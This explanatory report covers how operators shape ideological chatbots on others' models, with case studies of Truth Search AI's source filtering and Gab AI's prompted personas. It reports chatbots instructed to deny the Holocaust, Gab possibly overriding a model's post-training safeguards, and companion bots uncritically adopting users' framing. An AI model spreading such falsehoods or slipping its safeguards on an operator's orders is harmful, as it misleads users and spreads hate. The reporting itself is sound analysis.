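# Ideological chatbots built on shared AI models

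## How a chatbot is assembled, and where its values can be set

Ideological chatbots are conversational AI products whose makers promise answers that fit a political or religious outlook, such as conservatism, Christianity or Islam. Many of the companies behind them have never trained an AI model and instead build on one that somebody else made. Truth Search AI adds a choice of sources to the search service Perplexity. Gab AI runs its chatbot Arya on a model it has not clearly identified, and adds written instructions. The researcher David Rozado made RightWingGPT by giving an existing OpenAI model further political training, for under $300.

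Additions of this kind may change a chatbot's values or only its manner of speaking. The difference matters to anyone who expects competition between AI companies to give users a choice of outlook, and it depends partly on the stage at which the addition is made. Building a chatbot involves pretraining on raw text from the internet, post-training and sometimes fine-tuning, followed by a system prompt, retrieval, an output filter and hosting on somebody's computers. The question "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?" can show what each stage contributes.

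### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to calculate how likely each token (a word or fragment of a word) is to come next in a text. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The resulting pretrained model does little except continue text. Given the tax question, it might add a second exam question, or carry on in the style of a newspaper column or an angry forum post. The probability of each kind of continuation roughly reflects how common it is in the training data.

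The choice of texts is therefore the earliest point at which someone could set a chatbot's values. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of three openly documented model families and used other language models to sort the documents by political lean. In the largest collection, used to train OLMo 3, left-leaning documents made up 3.84% and right-leaning documents 2.17%, and the rest were neutral. The models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with those in the documents (0.88 on average), although a correlation cannot show that different documents would have produced different positions. Taxation was one of the topics emphasized in the right-leaning documents, so a model's overall lean may be a poor guide to its answer on taxes.

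Only the developer controls pretraining, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. An operator (the company that offers a chatbot to the public) could in principle pretrain its own model on a corpus chosen to match its convictions, but few could afford to.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers in which raters have marked the one they prefer, and increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching a goal such as a correct solution. At this stage the model learns to give the familiar answer to the tax question, a summary of the arguments on each side with no verdict, if the examples and ratings favour such answers. They could equally favour answers that give a verdict. The developer controls this stage too, and its share of the cost is growing. Palazzolo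 reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training gives a model its lean. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with the chat versions that the same companies made from them. Each model read short accounts of a clash between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, and had to pick the side that had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven pretrained models were near neutral. After post-training, all three Western models had moved away from China and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and was the only Chinese model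 that ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent concede that a pretrained model may have a lean that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal.

On policy issues, however, the lean seems to appear during pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretrained version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished one. Political material made up a smaller share of the post-training data, but it leaned further left. The example conversations included about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in the main pretraining collection. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked social stereotypes, such as those about gender and race, through more than 780 saved stages of training. In one small OLMo model, the sharpest rise came within the first 7% of pretraining, and later training left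 the overall level largely unchanged.

None of these models has more than about 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The three groups also measured different things, so all of them may be right. A preference between countries could come from post-training while a view on welfare comes from the corpus. The dispute changes little in practice for the maker of an ideological chatbot, who starts with a model that has already gone through both stages and has whatever lean they left.

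### What an operator can add

A product's underlying model is the finished model it runs on, and the supplier is the company or group that makes or hosts that model. Everything an operator adds comes after the supplier's work.

Fine-tuning changes a model most deeply. It trains an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples, which alters the weights. Operators can do this on their own machines with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Some suppliers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service. It has been cheap for years. From the New World, a website that proposed fine-tuning as a tool of AI policy, gave a price of $8 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and cited an experiment that cost 3 cents per million with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. To get a conservative answer on taxes, an operator would write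 hundreds of questions about economics and pair each with an answer that stresses growth, incentives and property rights. Training on these pairs makes such answers more likely, and perhaps also similar answers on subjects the examples didn't cover.

From the New World argued that because some leading models score as neutral on political orientation tests, any bias from the training data must be either insignificant or trivial to correct. These tests are fixed questionnaires, such as the Political Compass, that place the respondent on one or more political scales. But a neutral result covers only the opinions a model states on a few dozen items. A model could score exactly at the centre and still handle a request for help with a campaign leaflet very differently depending on the party.

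A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. It does not change the model's weights. The model receives the instructions and the user's question as one text, and post-training has made it likely to follow the instructions. "You are a conservative assistant who favours low taxes and limited government" may be enough to turn the two-sided summary into a case against the increase. An operator can write a system prompt in an afternoon and change it at any time, and pays a small charge for the extra tokens sent with each question. The prompt can set tone, opinions and forbidden subjects. It is less effective where it conflicts with the supplier's post-training, since the model may then ignore the instructions or follow them only in part.

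Retrieval changes the evidence available to the model. Before the model answers, a search program looks up documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. Whoever runs the search, either the operator or a search supplier, decides which documents are eligible. If the permitted sites for the tax question are three free-market think tanks and one sympathetic news channel, the model may report, with citations, that higher rates drive investment abroad, even though nobody has instructed it to be conservative. A user who checks the citations will find them accurate. Retrieval costs a search fee and some extra tokens. It has little effect on questions that the model answers without looking anything up, and the model can still draw on its training when it interprets the search results.

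The last step is an output filter, a separate program that checks the draft answer and lets it through, blocks it, or sends it back for another attempt. It can be anything from a list of banned words to a second language model. Both the operator and the supplier may run one, for different reasons. An operator could, for example, block any draft that endorses a wealth tax. A simple filter costs almost nothing, and one that uses a second model adds roughly the price of another short request. Filters are good at suppressing answers but clumsy at producing a worldview, because they act only on what the model has already written.

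Many operators use an API, a paid connection through which their software sends text to another company's model and gets the answer back. The supplier hosts the model and decides which version answers and on what terms. Operators can instead download an open-weight model and host it themselves. A hobbyist can do this with a small model. Bladon and Bent ran all fourteen of theirs on a single consumer graphics card. A large open-weight model needs a rack of specialised chips or a rented share of a data centre, but once the operator has its copy, nobody else can alter it.

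Here, a "thin layer" means a system prompt, source filter or small fine-tune added to someone else's model to give a product its stated values. It is thin because the operator builds little compared with the model's supplier, but even one sentence in a system prompt can reverse the answer to the tax question.

### The cost of training and the cost of access

Operators work this way largely because training a leading model is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The highest training costs have kept rising, but how fast is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's own cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost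 only about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, a far smaller increase than that growth rate would have produced. Both figures rest on patchy data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. It also reports that companies now make over 90% of notable models and that the leading ones come from a small number of organisations.

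Final training runs accounted for a minority of research computing at each of the three AI companies Epoch AI compared. The rest went to experiments and other development. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that sum covers much besides training.

Access to a finished model costs very little by comparison. The Decoder, a news site, reported 2026 tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which an average programming task cost $2.49 with Grok 4.5, $5.07 with GPT-5.5 and $11.80 with Claude Fable 5. Such a task uses millions of tokens, while an answer to the tax question, with a long system prompt and several retrieved articles, might use ten thousand. At the average price per token in those tests, the answer would cost a cent or two. Even at the highest of the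 three rates, the $490 million for Grok 4 would buy some 30 billion answers. These estimates are rough, because suppliers charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and the mix differs between programming and chat.

Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A company that wants its own copy of a model needs an open-weight one, which is somewhat less capable, though perhaps not by much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. A small firm with a political or religious mission can therefore get fluency and general knowledge from a borrowed model at a price that subscriptions can cover, and spend its effort on the chatbot's values.

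### Four tests of depth

In this report, "depth" means how far a change of values reaches. The four tests of depth are breadth, consistency, persistence and conduct. They were created for this report to compare very different products, and another writer might well divide the subject differently.

Breadth is how far a chatbot's political lean extends to topics the operator never mentioned. If a system prompt names taxes, abortion and immigration, a tester would ask about rent control, prison sentences or the history of trade unions. A chatbot that is conservative on the three named topics but gives the underlying model's usual answers on everything else has a narrow lean, even if it sounds emphatic on taxes.

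To check consistency, the tester asks the same question many times in different words. One reply proves little, because a model chooses its tokens partly at random and small changes in phrasing can change the answer. Ceron and colleagues wrote six versions of each policy statement, including a negation and a reversal of its meaning, combined them with twelve forms of instruction, and sampled each combination thirty times, for 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model supported or opposed the policy almost every time, and a score near 0 means that it wavered. Bladon and Bent used a stricter test, asking first which country had acted more justifiably and then which had acted less justifiably. If the model has a real preference, its answer should reverse. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed, which suggests that much of an apparent lean can come from the wording.

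Persistence is whether a chatbot's lean remains once the prompt or filter is removed. If the sentence about low taxes is deleted from the prompt, the underlying model goes back to its two-sided summary, but a fine-tuned model keeps its lean because the lean is in the weights. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial product because they do not control the system prompt. They have to infer the result from what the operator discloses about its methods or from experiments on open-weight models.

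Conduct covers what the model refuses, which sources it treats as evidence and what it does when it acts for a user. A tester could request one speech for a wealth tax and one against it, then compare the effort in each. The tester could also supply two studies of equal quality with opposite findings and see which one the model discounts. If the chatbot can also act, the tester could give it a small budget to divide among charities. Political orientation tests miss nearly all of this. A chatbot can say it firmly opposes higher taxes, yet give the same help as the general assistant it is built on when a user wants help with a family budget or a school essay on the welfare state.

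## Truth Search AI: a choice of sources on top of Perplexity

On 6 August 2025 Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, began a public test of an AI search tool called Truth Search AI. Users type a question and receive a short written answer with links. Perplexity, which answers questions the same way on its own website, supplies the search engine and the language model. As far as outsiders can tell, Trump Media's main addition is a list of websites the answers may draw on. No tester has reported signs of a political system prompt or political fine-tuning, so the product comes close to showing the effect of a source filter alone.

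### Who controls what

In its press release, Trump Media (2025) quoted Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, who promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations". Trump Media also said the tool would "exponentially increase the amount of information available to its users", which eWeek repeated in *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* (2025). Axios noted in *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* that the announcement did not mention any limit on sources.

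Trump Media is a customer of Perplexity's Sonar API, which went on sale in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches Sonar API for building applications with search capabilities* (2025) described two editions, Sonar and Sonar Pro, both using Perplexity's Sonar language models. Reports of Truth Search AI's launch did not make clear which edition Truth Social had chosen. The cheaper edition cost $5 per thousand searches plus $1 per 750,000 words of input and output combined, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity adds source citation to its Sonar API for better search capabilities*.

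At those prices the tool would be cheap to run. *Going Nuclear* (2026), Jem Bartholomew's article for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), cites an estimate that Truth Social had 22.5 million visits in March 2026. If every visit had included one question and each exchange had been 750 words long, the month's bill would have been about $135,000. Perplexity declined to disclose the terms of the deal, as Storyboard18 reported in *Donald Trump's Truth Social challenges Google with Perplexity AI partnership* (2025), so the real figure could be quite different. Whatever the bill, Truth Social got an AI feature without paying to build one, as Engadget pointed out in *Trump's Truth Social launches AI search powered by Perplexity*.

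In February 2025, Perplexity released a version of Sonar that it had made by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The fine-tuning was meant to make answers more accurate and easier to read, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches new ultra-fast AI search model Sonar*. AI News noted in *Perplexity Unveils Sonar* that API customers could use this version too. If Truth Social's requests went to it that August, three companies shaped every answer. Meta had done the pretraining and the original post-training, Perplexity had adapted the model to search, and Trump Media decided which sites the search could cover.

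Neither company has firmly confirmed that last part. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social was one of tens of thousands of developers using the API, and that Truth Social would be responsible for any limit on sources. Perplexity's spokesman Jesse Dwyer first told Drew Harwell of the Washington Post that Truth Social had used a "source selection" feature, though Perplexity did not know which websites it had picked. He later said only that Truth Social had "probably" used it, explaining that Perplexity neither sees nor controls its customers' API settings. *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) gives both versions. If Truth Social did use Perplexity's filter, Perplexity's servers would have to receive the list of websites to apply it, so Dwyer presumably meant that Perplexity has a policy of not looking.

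Trump Media did not reply to Axios, and its spokeswoman responded to the Post's questions by attacking its reporters. Storyboard18 reported that Perplexity denied the charge of bias and said the AI relies on a wide range of sources. The evidence for a filter therefore comes from the links that users saw.

### From question to cited answer

Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, an early tester, asked the tool, "Are Trump's tariffs improving the economy?" To answer, Truth Social's software would first send Perplexity a request containing the question and several settings. A programmer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Search_domain_filter argument for Python API*, includes a sample of such a request. One line names the Sonar model, and another lists three permitted websites, which cover philanthropy and the environment. A developer can change the list without changing the model.

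TanStack, a maker of open-source programming tools, documents the same kind of filter for Perplexity's related Search API. A developer can list up to 20 items to allow or up to 20 to block, but cannot combine the two. An item can be a whole site, a section of a site, or a web-address ending such as .gov.

Perplexity's search program then looks for pages that match the question, but only on the permitted sites. If a university is not on the list, its economist's study of tariffs can reach the answer only through a permitted outlet that has written about it, even if the study is the best match on the whole web. The program ranks the pages it finds and passes on the material that seems most relevant.

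The model summarizes the retrieved passages, and the answer appears with links to the sources. Weatherbed reported in *Truth Social's new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News* that the tariff question produced five links, all to Fox Business. Even so, according to the summary, the tariffs had "not improved the overall U.S. economy" and were associated with a net negative effect, though some sectors had benefited.

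These links are weaker evidence than they look. CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested eight search tools, including Perplexity's free and paid versions, and found invented links and citations of copied articles across the group. A link to Fox Business beside a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from Fox Business, because the model may have supplied it from its training.

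### Why the filter leaves the model unchanged

In the usual notation, the model draws each answer from a probability distribution:

P<sub>θ</sub>(answer | question, instructions, passages)

Here θ is the model's weights, which were fixed before Trump Media sent its first question. The source filter changes only the passages. If all the passages praise tariffs, a favourable summary becomes more likely, just as it would if a user of any other chatbot pasted in the same articles. But how the model handles evidence depends on θ, including how much weight it gives to an official statistic, when it attributes a claim to someone instead of stating it as fact, and how readily it challenges a premise in the question that the evidence does not support.

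This explains how an answer can judge Trump's tariffs unfavourably while citing five links to a business channel popular with conservatives. A Fox Business article may report a forecast of slower growth or quote a critical economist. A model trained to summarise accurately will include that, and a list of websites contains no instruction to defend the president. If Trump Media deleted the list, the next answer would be an ordinary Perplexity answer, so the change has no depth on the persistence test.

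### Narrow sources, familiar answers

On launch day, Axios put seven questions to Truth Search AI and the free public version of Perplexity at roughly the same time. Five were about Trump: the events of 6 January 2021, his impeachment, his criminal convictions, the 2020 election and, less directly, Hunter Biden's laptop. The other two asked whether Hillary Clinton had ever been charged with a crime and whether the new "Naked Gun" film was any good. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. The tool's other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's own site linked to Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR, Esquire and Politico, among others. The two services shared no sources, but most of their answers were similar.

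The film question has no obvious political side, so the narrow sourcing there suggests that the filter applies to every query, not just sensitive ones. If the 20-item limit also applies to the Sonar API, Truth Social could not have got these results by blocking sites, because blocking 20 would still leave most of the web. A short list of permitted sites fits the results much better, though it is harder to guess which sites are on it.

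That list may have contained more than news outlets. When a WIRED journalist asked the tool how to cope with media bias, it advised "Diversify your sources" and gave five citations. Four were Fox News articles, according to the excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025). The fifth was a 400-page report from the US health department that had little to do with the question. A single entry on the list for the department's site, or for all .gov addresses, would explain that citation.

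Harwell examined the answers and found that many contradicted Trump. Truth Search AI said that tariffs are a tax on Americans, that the 2020 election wasn't stolen, and that the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments pose a potential conflict of interest. An answer about 6 January used the word "insurrection" and linked the violence to Trump's "baseless claims of widespread election fraud". Harwell took some questions directly from Trump's posts of the previous week. Trump had written that crime in Washington was "totally out of control", but the tool cited substantial declines in violent crime through 2024. Trump had also credited tariffs with lifting the stock market, but the tool pointed to other causes, such as higher corporate earnings.

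Not every answer went against Trump. The tool agreed that AI was one of the most important technological revolutions in history. When the site 404 Media, whose tests Weatherbed also described, asked "Is Trump in the Epstein files?", the tool quickly dismissed any criminal involvement on his part in Jeffrey Epstein's sex trafficking. When the site asked about tariffs, the tool gave another negative assessment.

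Two things could explain the contradictions, and the journalists' tests cannot separate them. The first is that conservative outlets publish many inconvenient facts. When Harwell asked for the best president, the answer cited a Fox News article for the fact that Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents in recent polls. The second is that the model was trained on years of coverage of the 2020 election and may have relied on that regardless of what the retrieved passages contained. David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, told Harwell that people in power can assert that yesterday's truth no longer holds, but "they can't change the things that were actually said in previous years".

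A week after the launch, Android Authority published a longer comparison, *I pit Truth Social's Perplexity-powered Truth AI against Perplexity Pro* (2025). Asked to assess the successes and failures of the Biden administration's economic policy, Perplexity Pro drew on as many as 20 sources, including the New York Times, Bloomberg and university research, while Truth Search AI relied mainly on Fox News, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. The reviewer, Dhruv Bhutani, saw no significant bias in the answers, but Truth Search AI's were often thinner. On electric cars, for instance, Perplexity Pro covered the emissions from manufacturing and the dependence on the power grid, while Truth Search AI covered only tailpipe emissions and the benefits of renewable charging. Truth Search AI also could not summarise its own previous answer, because it treated each question as a new conversation. The filter may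 not be the reason for the thinner answers, since Perplexity Pro is a paid product that may use a different model and run more searches.

### The tool after its launch

Devin Nunes, then Trump Media's chief executive, had promised at the launch to "refine and expand" the search function in response to feedback. Three months later, the answers had not moved noticeably towards Trump. The political news site The Bulwark asked the tool five questions, which The Independent described in *Trump's own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims*. The answer on whether the tariffs cost Americans money began with "Yes". Another was that courts, official investigations and Trump's own advisers had found no evidence of a rigged election. The tool also contradicted him on grocery prices and on the foreign wars he says he ended. Trump Media may have tried and failed to change such answers, or may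 never have tried.

In May 2026 Bartholomew found that the tool kept crashing. It did answer "What's the latest news on the Iran war?", citing ten sources, all from Fox News. The article does not describe the answer. One query is weak evidence, but the result matches what Axios had found nine months earlier and suggests that the source list was still in place.

There is no later published evidence that the tool works. Truth Social was still running in November 2026, when Landymore (2026) reviewed Trump Media's third-quarter results in *The Only Thing Driving Truth Social's Revenue*. Revenue was about $3 million, including about $1.3 million from the Truth API, a paid feed that delivers posts by Trump and others early and is unrelated to Perplexity's API, and $523,000 from the streaming service Truth+. Landymore does not mention AI search. It is unclear whether Truth Search AI still answers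 questions in late 2026, and with which model. Perplexity may well have replaced the Llama-based Sonar by now.

### How much control a source list gives

The source filter matters even though the answers often contradicted Trump, because whoever picks the sources decides which facts can reach the reader. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by leaving something out. Bhutani found no significant bias but warned that the narrow sourcing could leave answers incomplete. It may also have caused an error in one answer, for which four of the sources were Fox News. Asked about public feeling towards the Trump administration, Truth Search AI gave much the same analysis as Perplexity Pro but got the approval ratings significantly wrong.

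The filter should matter most for recent events, because the model's training contains nothing about them. A model can answer questions about the 2020 election from the large body of court rulings and reporting in its training data, but for this morning's news from Iran it has only the passages it receives. Bartholomew recounts that on 23 March 2026 Trump announced "very good and productive conversations" with Iran, and Iranian officials denied that any talks had taken place. A summary built from ten articles by one outlet will contain that denial only if the outlet reported it and the search program selected the passage. In a cruder example of this dependence, DuckDuckGo's AI search assistant repeated a fabricated story, as Mirchandani (2026) reported in *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI*.

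Following the links in a Truth Search AI answer doesn't help readers check it much, because they lead to the same few outlets. Trump Media did not indicate in its announcement that others were missing.

Still, choosing which newsrooms the tool can draw on gives an operator only rough control over its conclusions. Fox News and the Washington Times report court rulings and economic data, which the model includes in its summaries. An operator who wanted the tool to call the 2020 election stolen could allow only sites that say so, but the model might still attribute the claim to those sites or mention court rulings from its training data. Getting it to state the claim as fact would probably take written instructions or further training.

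Someone with a Sonar account could easily measure the effect of source choice by sending the same questions with and without a list of the outlets seen on Truth Social and comparing the answers. The questions could cover both old controversies and the week's news. At January 2025 prices, asking a hundred questions thirty times with the list and thirty times without it would cost about $36.

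## Gab AI: written instructions on a model its maker has not clearly identified

Gab, an American social network founded in 2016 and popular with the far right, gives its chatbots written instructions about what to believe, which Truth Search AI seems to lack. In January 2024 it opened Gab AI, where users can talk to the default assistant, Arya, or pick from a catalogue of characters. Outsiders know something about the instructions and a good deal about the chatbots' answers, but much less about the underlying model.

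### From "no filters" to written beliefs

Andrew Torba, Gab's founder and chief executive, began arguing for a Gab AI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Thalen, in *'Based AI'*, quotes Torba complaining that every existing system had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" and proposing to build one without hate-speech filters. A few weeks later, Gab released its first product, an image generator called Gabby. Many users wanted a rival to ChatGPT instead, and Gab promised them one. Their complaint that ChatGPT was politically biased had some basis. Thalen reports that it declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one praising Joe Biden, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was trying to make its default settings more neutral.

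Torba thought AI companies' restrictions kept the truth out of their models' answers. In the month Gab AI opened, GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology, quoted his view that unrestricted AI "starts talking about taboo truths no one wants to hear". On that theory, Gab only had to find an unrestricted model to get the opinions Torba considered right.

Gab gave its chatbots written instructions rather than relying on the theory that a model reaches Torba's conclusions once its restrictions are removed. In *Gab launched 91 chatbots over the last month*, published by WIRED in February 2024, Gilbert (2024) reported that the new characters included versions of Adolf Hitler and Trump, and that several of the 91 denied the Holocaust or called climate change a scam. The headline of Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* of the article gives its main finding, that the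 racist chatbots "have been instructed to deny the Holocaust". Gab would not have needed such instructions if the theory were right. The research on pretrained models described earlier also counts against the theory, because the lean it found before post-training was mostly slight, and was to the left on policy questions.

An instruction to deny the Holocaust also goes further than "You are a conservative assistant who favours low taxes". Users can recognise a preference for low taxes as an opinion and discount it, but a chatbot instructed to deny the Holocaust will present a false claim about history as fact, possibly in answer to a question that had nothing to do with politics.

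The Hitler character attracted the most attention. The Daily Dot described a report by the World Jewish Congress and the group Fighting Online Antisemitism that singled out "Talk to Adolf Hitler" among chatbots spreading antisemitic conspiracy theories. Torba called the report bogus. He alleged that an operation to get Gab deplatformed began shortly after the report's release, with new accounts posting threats of violence that somebody then reported to Gab's business partners. Adam Hadley, who runs the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, told WIRED that people could use these "rudimentary" chatbots for radicalisation and propaganda. That description may well be accurate, because such a character takes very little work to make.

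### How a system prompt produces a character

USAi, a US government service that gives agencies access to models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, publishes some of the system prompts for its own chatbot. One prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant working for a government agency and includes an instruction to use a friendly and professional tone. A prompt for playing a historical figure can take the same form, with a name, a few facts about the person's life, some beliefs and a way of speaking.

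The description of the speaker is part of the text from which a language model predicts the next token, and the model has no separate setting for personality. The pretraining data included speeches, interviews, novels and forum arguments, in which the identity of the speaker is a strong clue to the next words. A passage headed "Remarks at a Trump rally" continues differently from one headed "Annual report of the central bank". Training a model to predict such passages therefore links descriptions of speakers to what those speakers tend to say. Post-training then makes the model likely to treat "You are a central banker" as an instruction to answer in that role, where a pretrained model might have continued the story.

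A simplified formula shows why a short description can have a large effect:

P(reply | text) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | text) × P(reply | c, text)

Here c stands for a kind of speaker, and the sum runs over all the kinds that the model can imitate. Suppose there are only two, a neutral assistant and a conservative columnist, and the user asks again whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The assistant opens with a flat "No" 2% of the time and the columnist 80% of the time. With no system prompt, the probability that the speaker is the assistant is 97%, so the chance of a "No" is 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.80, or about 4%. A prompt that describes the columnist might reverse the 97 and the 3, which would raise the chance of a "No" to about 78%. These numbers are invented, and a real model does not keep a list of speakers. But in both the example and a real chatbot, the prompt greatly raises the probability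 of arguments against taxation that the model could already produce, without adding new ones.

The effect can reinforce itself. Chat software normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new question, so the character's previous answers become further evidence of who is speaking. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots in conversations of up to ten prompts on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Once a chatbot had adopted a style of response, whether helpful or harmful, it often kept to it for the rest of the conversation.

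Gab's catalogue looks very much like the product of this method. Gab launched 91 chatbots in a month, or about three a day. It could have fine-tuned a separate model for each, since small fine-tunes were already cheap, but it would have had to collect suitable example conversations for all 91. One person could write 91 descriptions in a few days. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* puts the number of personas at over 100, so either the catalogue kept growing or the two counts used different rules. The same website offered both Hitler and Trump, who differ in period, language, biography and much of their politics. The simplest explanation is that the characters shared one model, or a few, and differed mostly in their written instructions.

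Several accounts nevertheless describe Gab's chatbots as "trained" to deny the Holocaust. They include the Daily Dot's summary of the World Jewish Congress report and an analysis for the Jerusalem Post by the Antisemitism Research Center, part of the Combat Antisemitism Movement. Technically, training changes a model's weights and a system prompt does not, although in ordinary English "trained" can mean much the same as "told". Neither account offers evidence that Gab changed any weights, and WIRED's headline uses "instructed".

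However, a description does not fully determine a character's behaviour. The ISD study included three companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, and the researchers gave a character on each the same traits, including curious, edgy, loyal and "unafraid to speak the truth". Nomi's character accepted the user's framing uncritically in 48.9% of its replies and Replika's in 42.5%, but Character.ai's did so in only 20.6%. The three companies presumably use different models and add their own instructions, and the study's results don't separate their effects.

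This matters particularly for Holocaust denial, because suppliers train their models to resist it. Across the nine mainstream products that Dukić and colleagues tested, 60.7% of replies to antisemitic prompts actively challenged the user, compared with 49% for misogyny. These results apply only loosely to Gab, because the researchers typed as users and an operator's system prompt carries more authority. Still, to get the same characters from its instructions, Gab probably needed a model whose post-training allowed them, or had to weaken that post-training first.

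### The model under Arya

In July 2025, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted a series of antisemitic messages, Torba sent Gab's users a promotional email that referred to "Our own model, Arya." The email, quoted by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, described Arya as the only model that consistently lands in "the right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass. Torba did not specify whether he meant the authoritarian or the libertarian right. Even if accurate, the result reveals little about how Gab built Arya, because either an instruction to answer as a right-wing Christian or fine-tuning would move almost any model's score.

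"Our own model" could mean a model that Gab pretrained from scratch, one it fine-tuned from another developer's model, or a product that Gab owns but runs on another developer's model. Gab has adapted other people's software before. Its social network has run on a modified copy of Mastodon, an open-source program, since 2019, and its discontinued web browser was a modified copy of Brave.

Torba's early plans did include training. VICE News reported that in January 2023 he spoke of training on 744 million Gab posts, "probably" with the Bible and posts from /pol/, a 4chan forum notorious for racism and antisemitism. Researchers who analysed Gab in 2018 found hate words in 5.4% of its posts, 2.4 times the rate on Twitter but less than half the rate on /pol/. A model trained heavily on this material would have picked up much of its outlook.

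The plan was affordable, at least as further training of an existing model. If a post averages 30 tokens, 744 million posts come to about 22 billion tokens. At 3 cents per million tokens, the lowest of the fine-tuning prices mentioned earlier, training a small open-weight model on all of them once would cost about $670. But 22 billion tokens is tiny for pretraining, since leading models train on trillions. Gab could therefore have made an existing model sound much like its own website, but it could not have trained a competitive model from scratch on its posts alone.

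It is unclear whether Gab ever carried out the plan. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate says that the model behind the personas was trained on content from Gab, but later in the same article says that there is no public information on how Gab AI was trained, fine-tuned or moderated. If the second statement is right, the first can hardly be based on documents, and it may come from Torba's 2023 remarks. The organization also infers from Arya's replies on X that Gab either left out the usual safeguards or deliberately overrode them through its instructions to the model.

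The table of ten chatbots in ISD's study marks Arya as not open-weight, but that column seems to describe the product people used rather than the model behind it. Meta's assistant, listed as "LLaMA via MetaAI", gets the same mark, although Meta has released the weights of many Llama models for anyone to download. An open-weight model running on Gab's computers could therefore also have received a "No". The table gives version numbers for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but none for Arya.

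Dukić and colleagues, who rated 162 of Arya's 180 replies as high-risk, attribute the level of risk more to a chatbot's design than to what users type. Their comparison of ten products supports this well. But "design" covers the underlying model, any fine-tuning and the system prompt, and outside tests cannot show how much each contributes. The researchers call for companies to be more open about their system prompts and about what they train their models to do. Gab would have to disclose both to show how much each part of Arya's design contributes to the risk.

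Gab's circumstances make it less likely that it trained its own model or rented a closed one. It could hardly have afforded to pretrain a leading model, since outside estimates put its active users at only about 100,000 in 2022. It could have trained a small model for far less, but had little reason to when better ones were available free. Renting a closed model through an API would have been easy, but Gab had good reason to avoid relying on large companies. In August 2018 Microsoft, which hosted the site, threatened to suspend it over antisemitic posts. That October, after a gunman who had posted on Gab murdered worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue, PayPal, the domain registrar GoDaddy and a new hosting company all dropped the site. A supplier of closed models could do the same, and its model would probably not follow some of Gab's instructions.

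Arya therefore seems most likely to run on an open-weight model, perhaps with some fine-tuning, on computers that Gab controls. This is an inference from costs and incentives, and no known document confirms it. Gab may also have changed models since 2024. A company can easily swap the model under a chatbot while keeping the same name and instructions, so the Arya that journalists used in 2024, the one that Torba advertised in 2025 and the one that ISD tested for its 2026 study may have run on quite different models.

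The missing information matters most for the persistence test. Arya would fail it if Gab only wrote instructions, and would largely pass if Gab trained the model on its users' posts. The two versions could give identical answers, so users can't tell from the political slant of a single reply which version produced it.

### Arya on X and in the press

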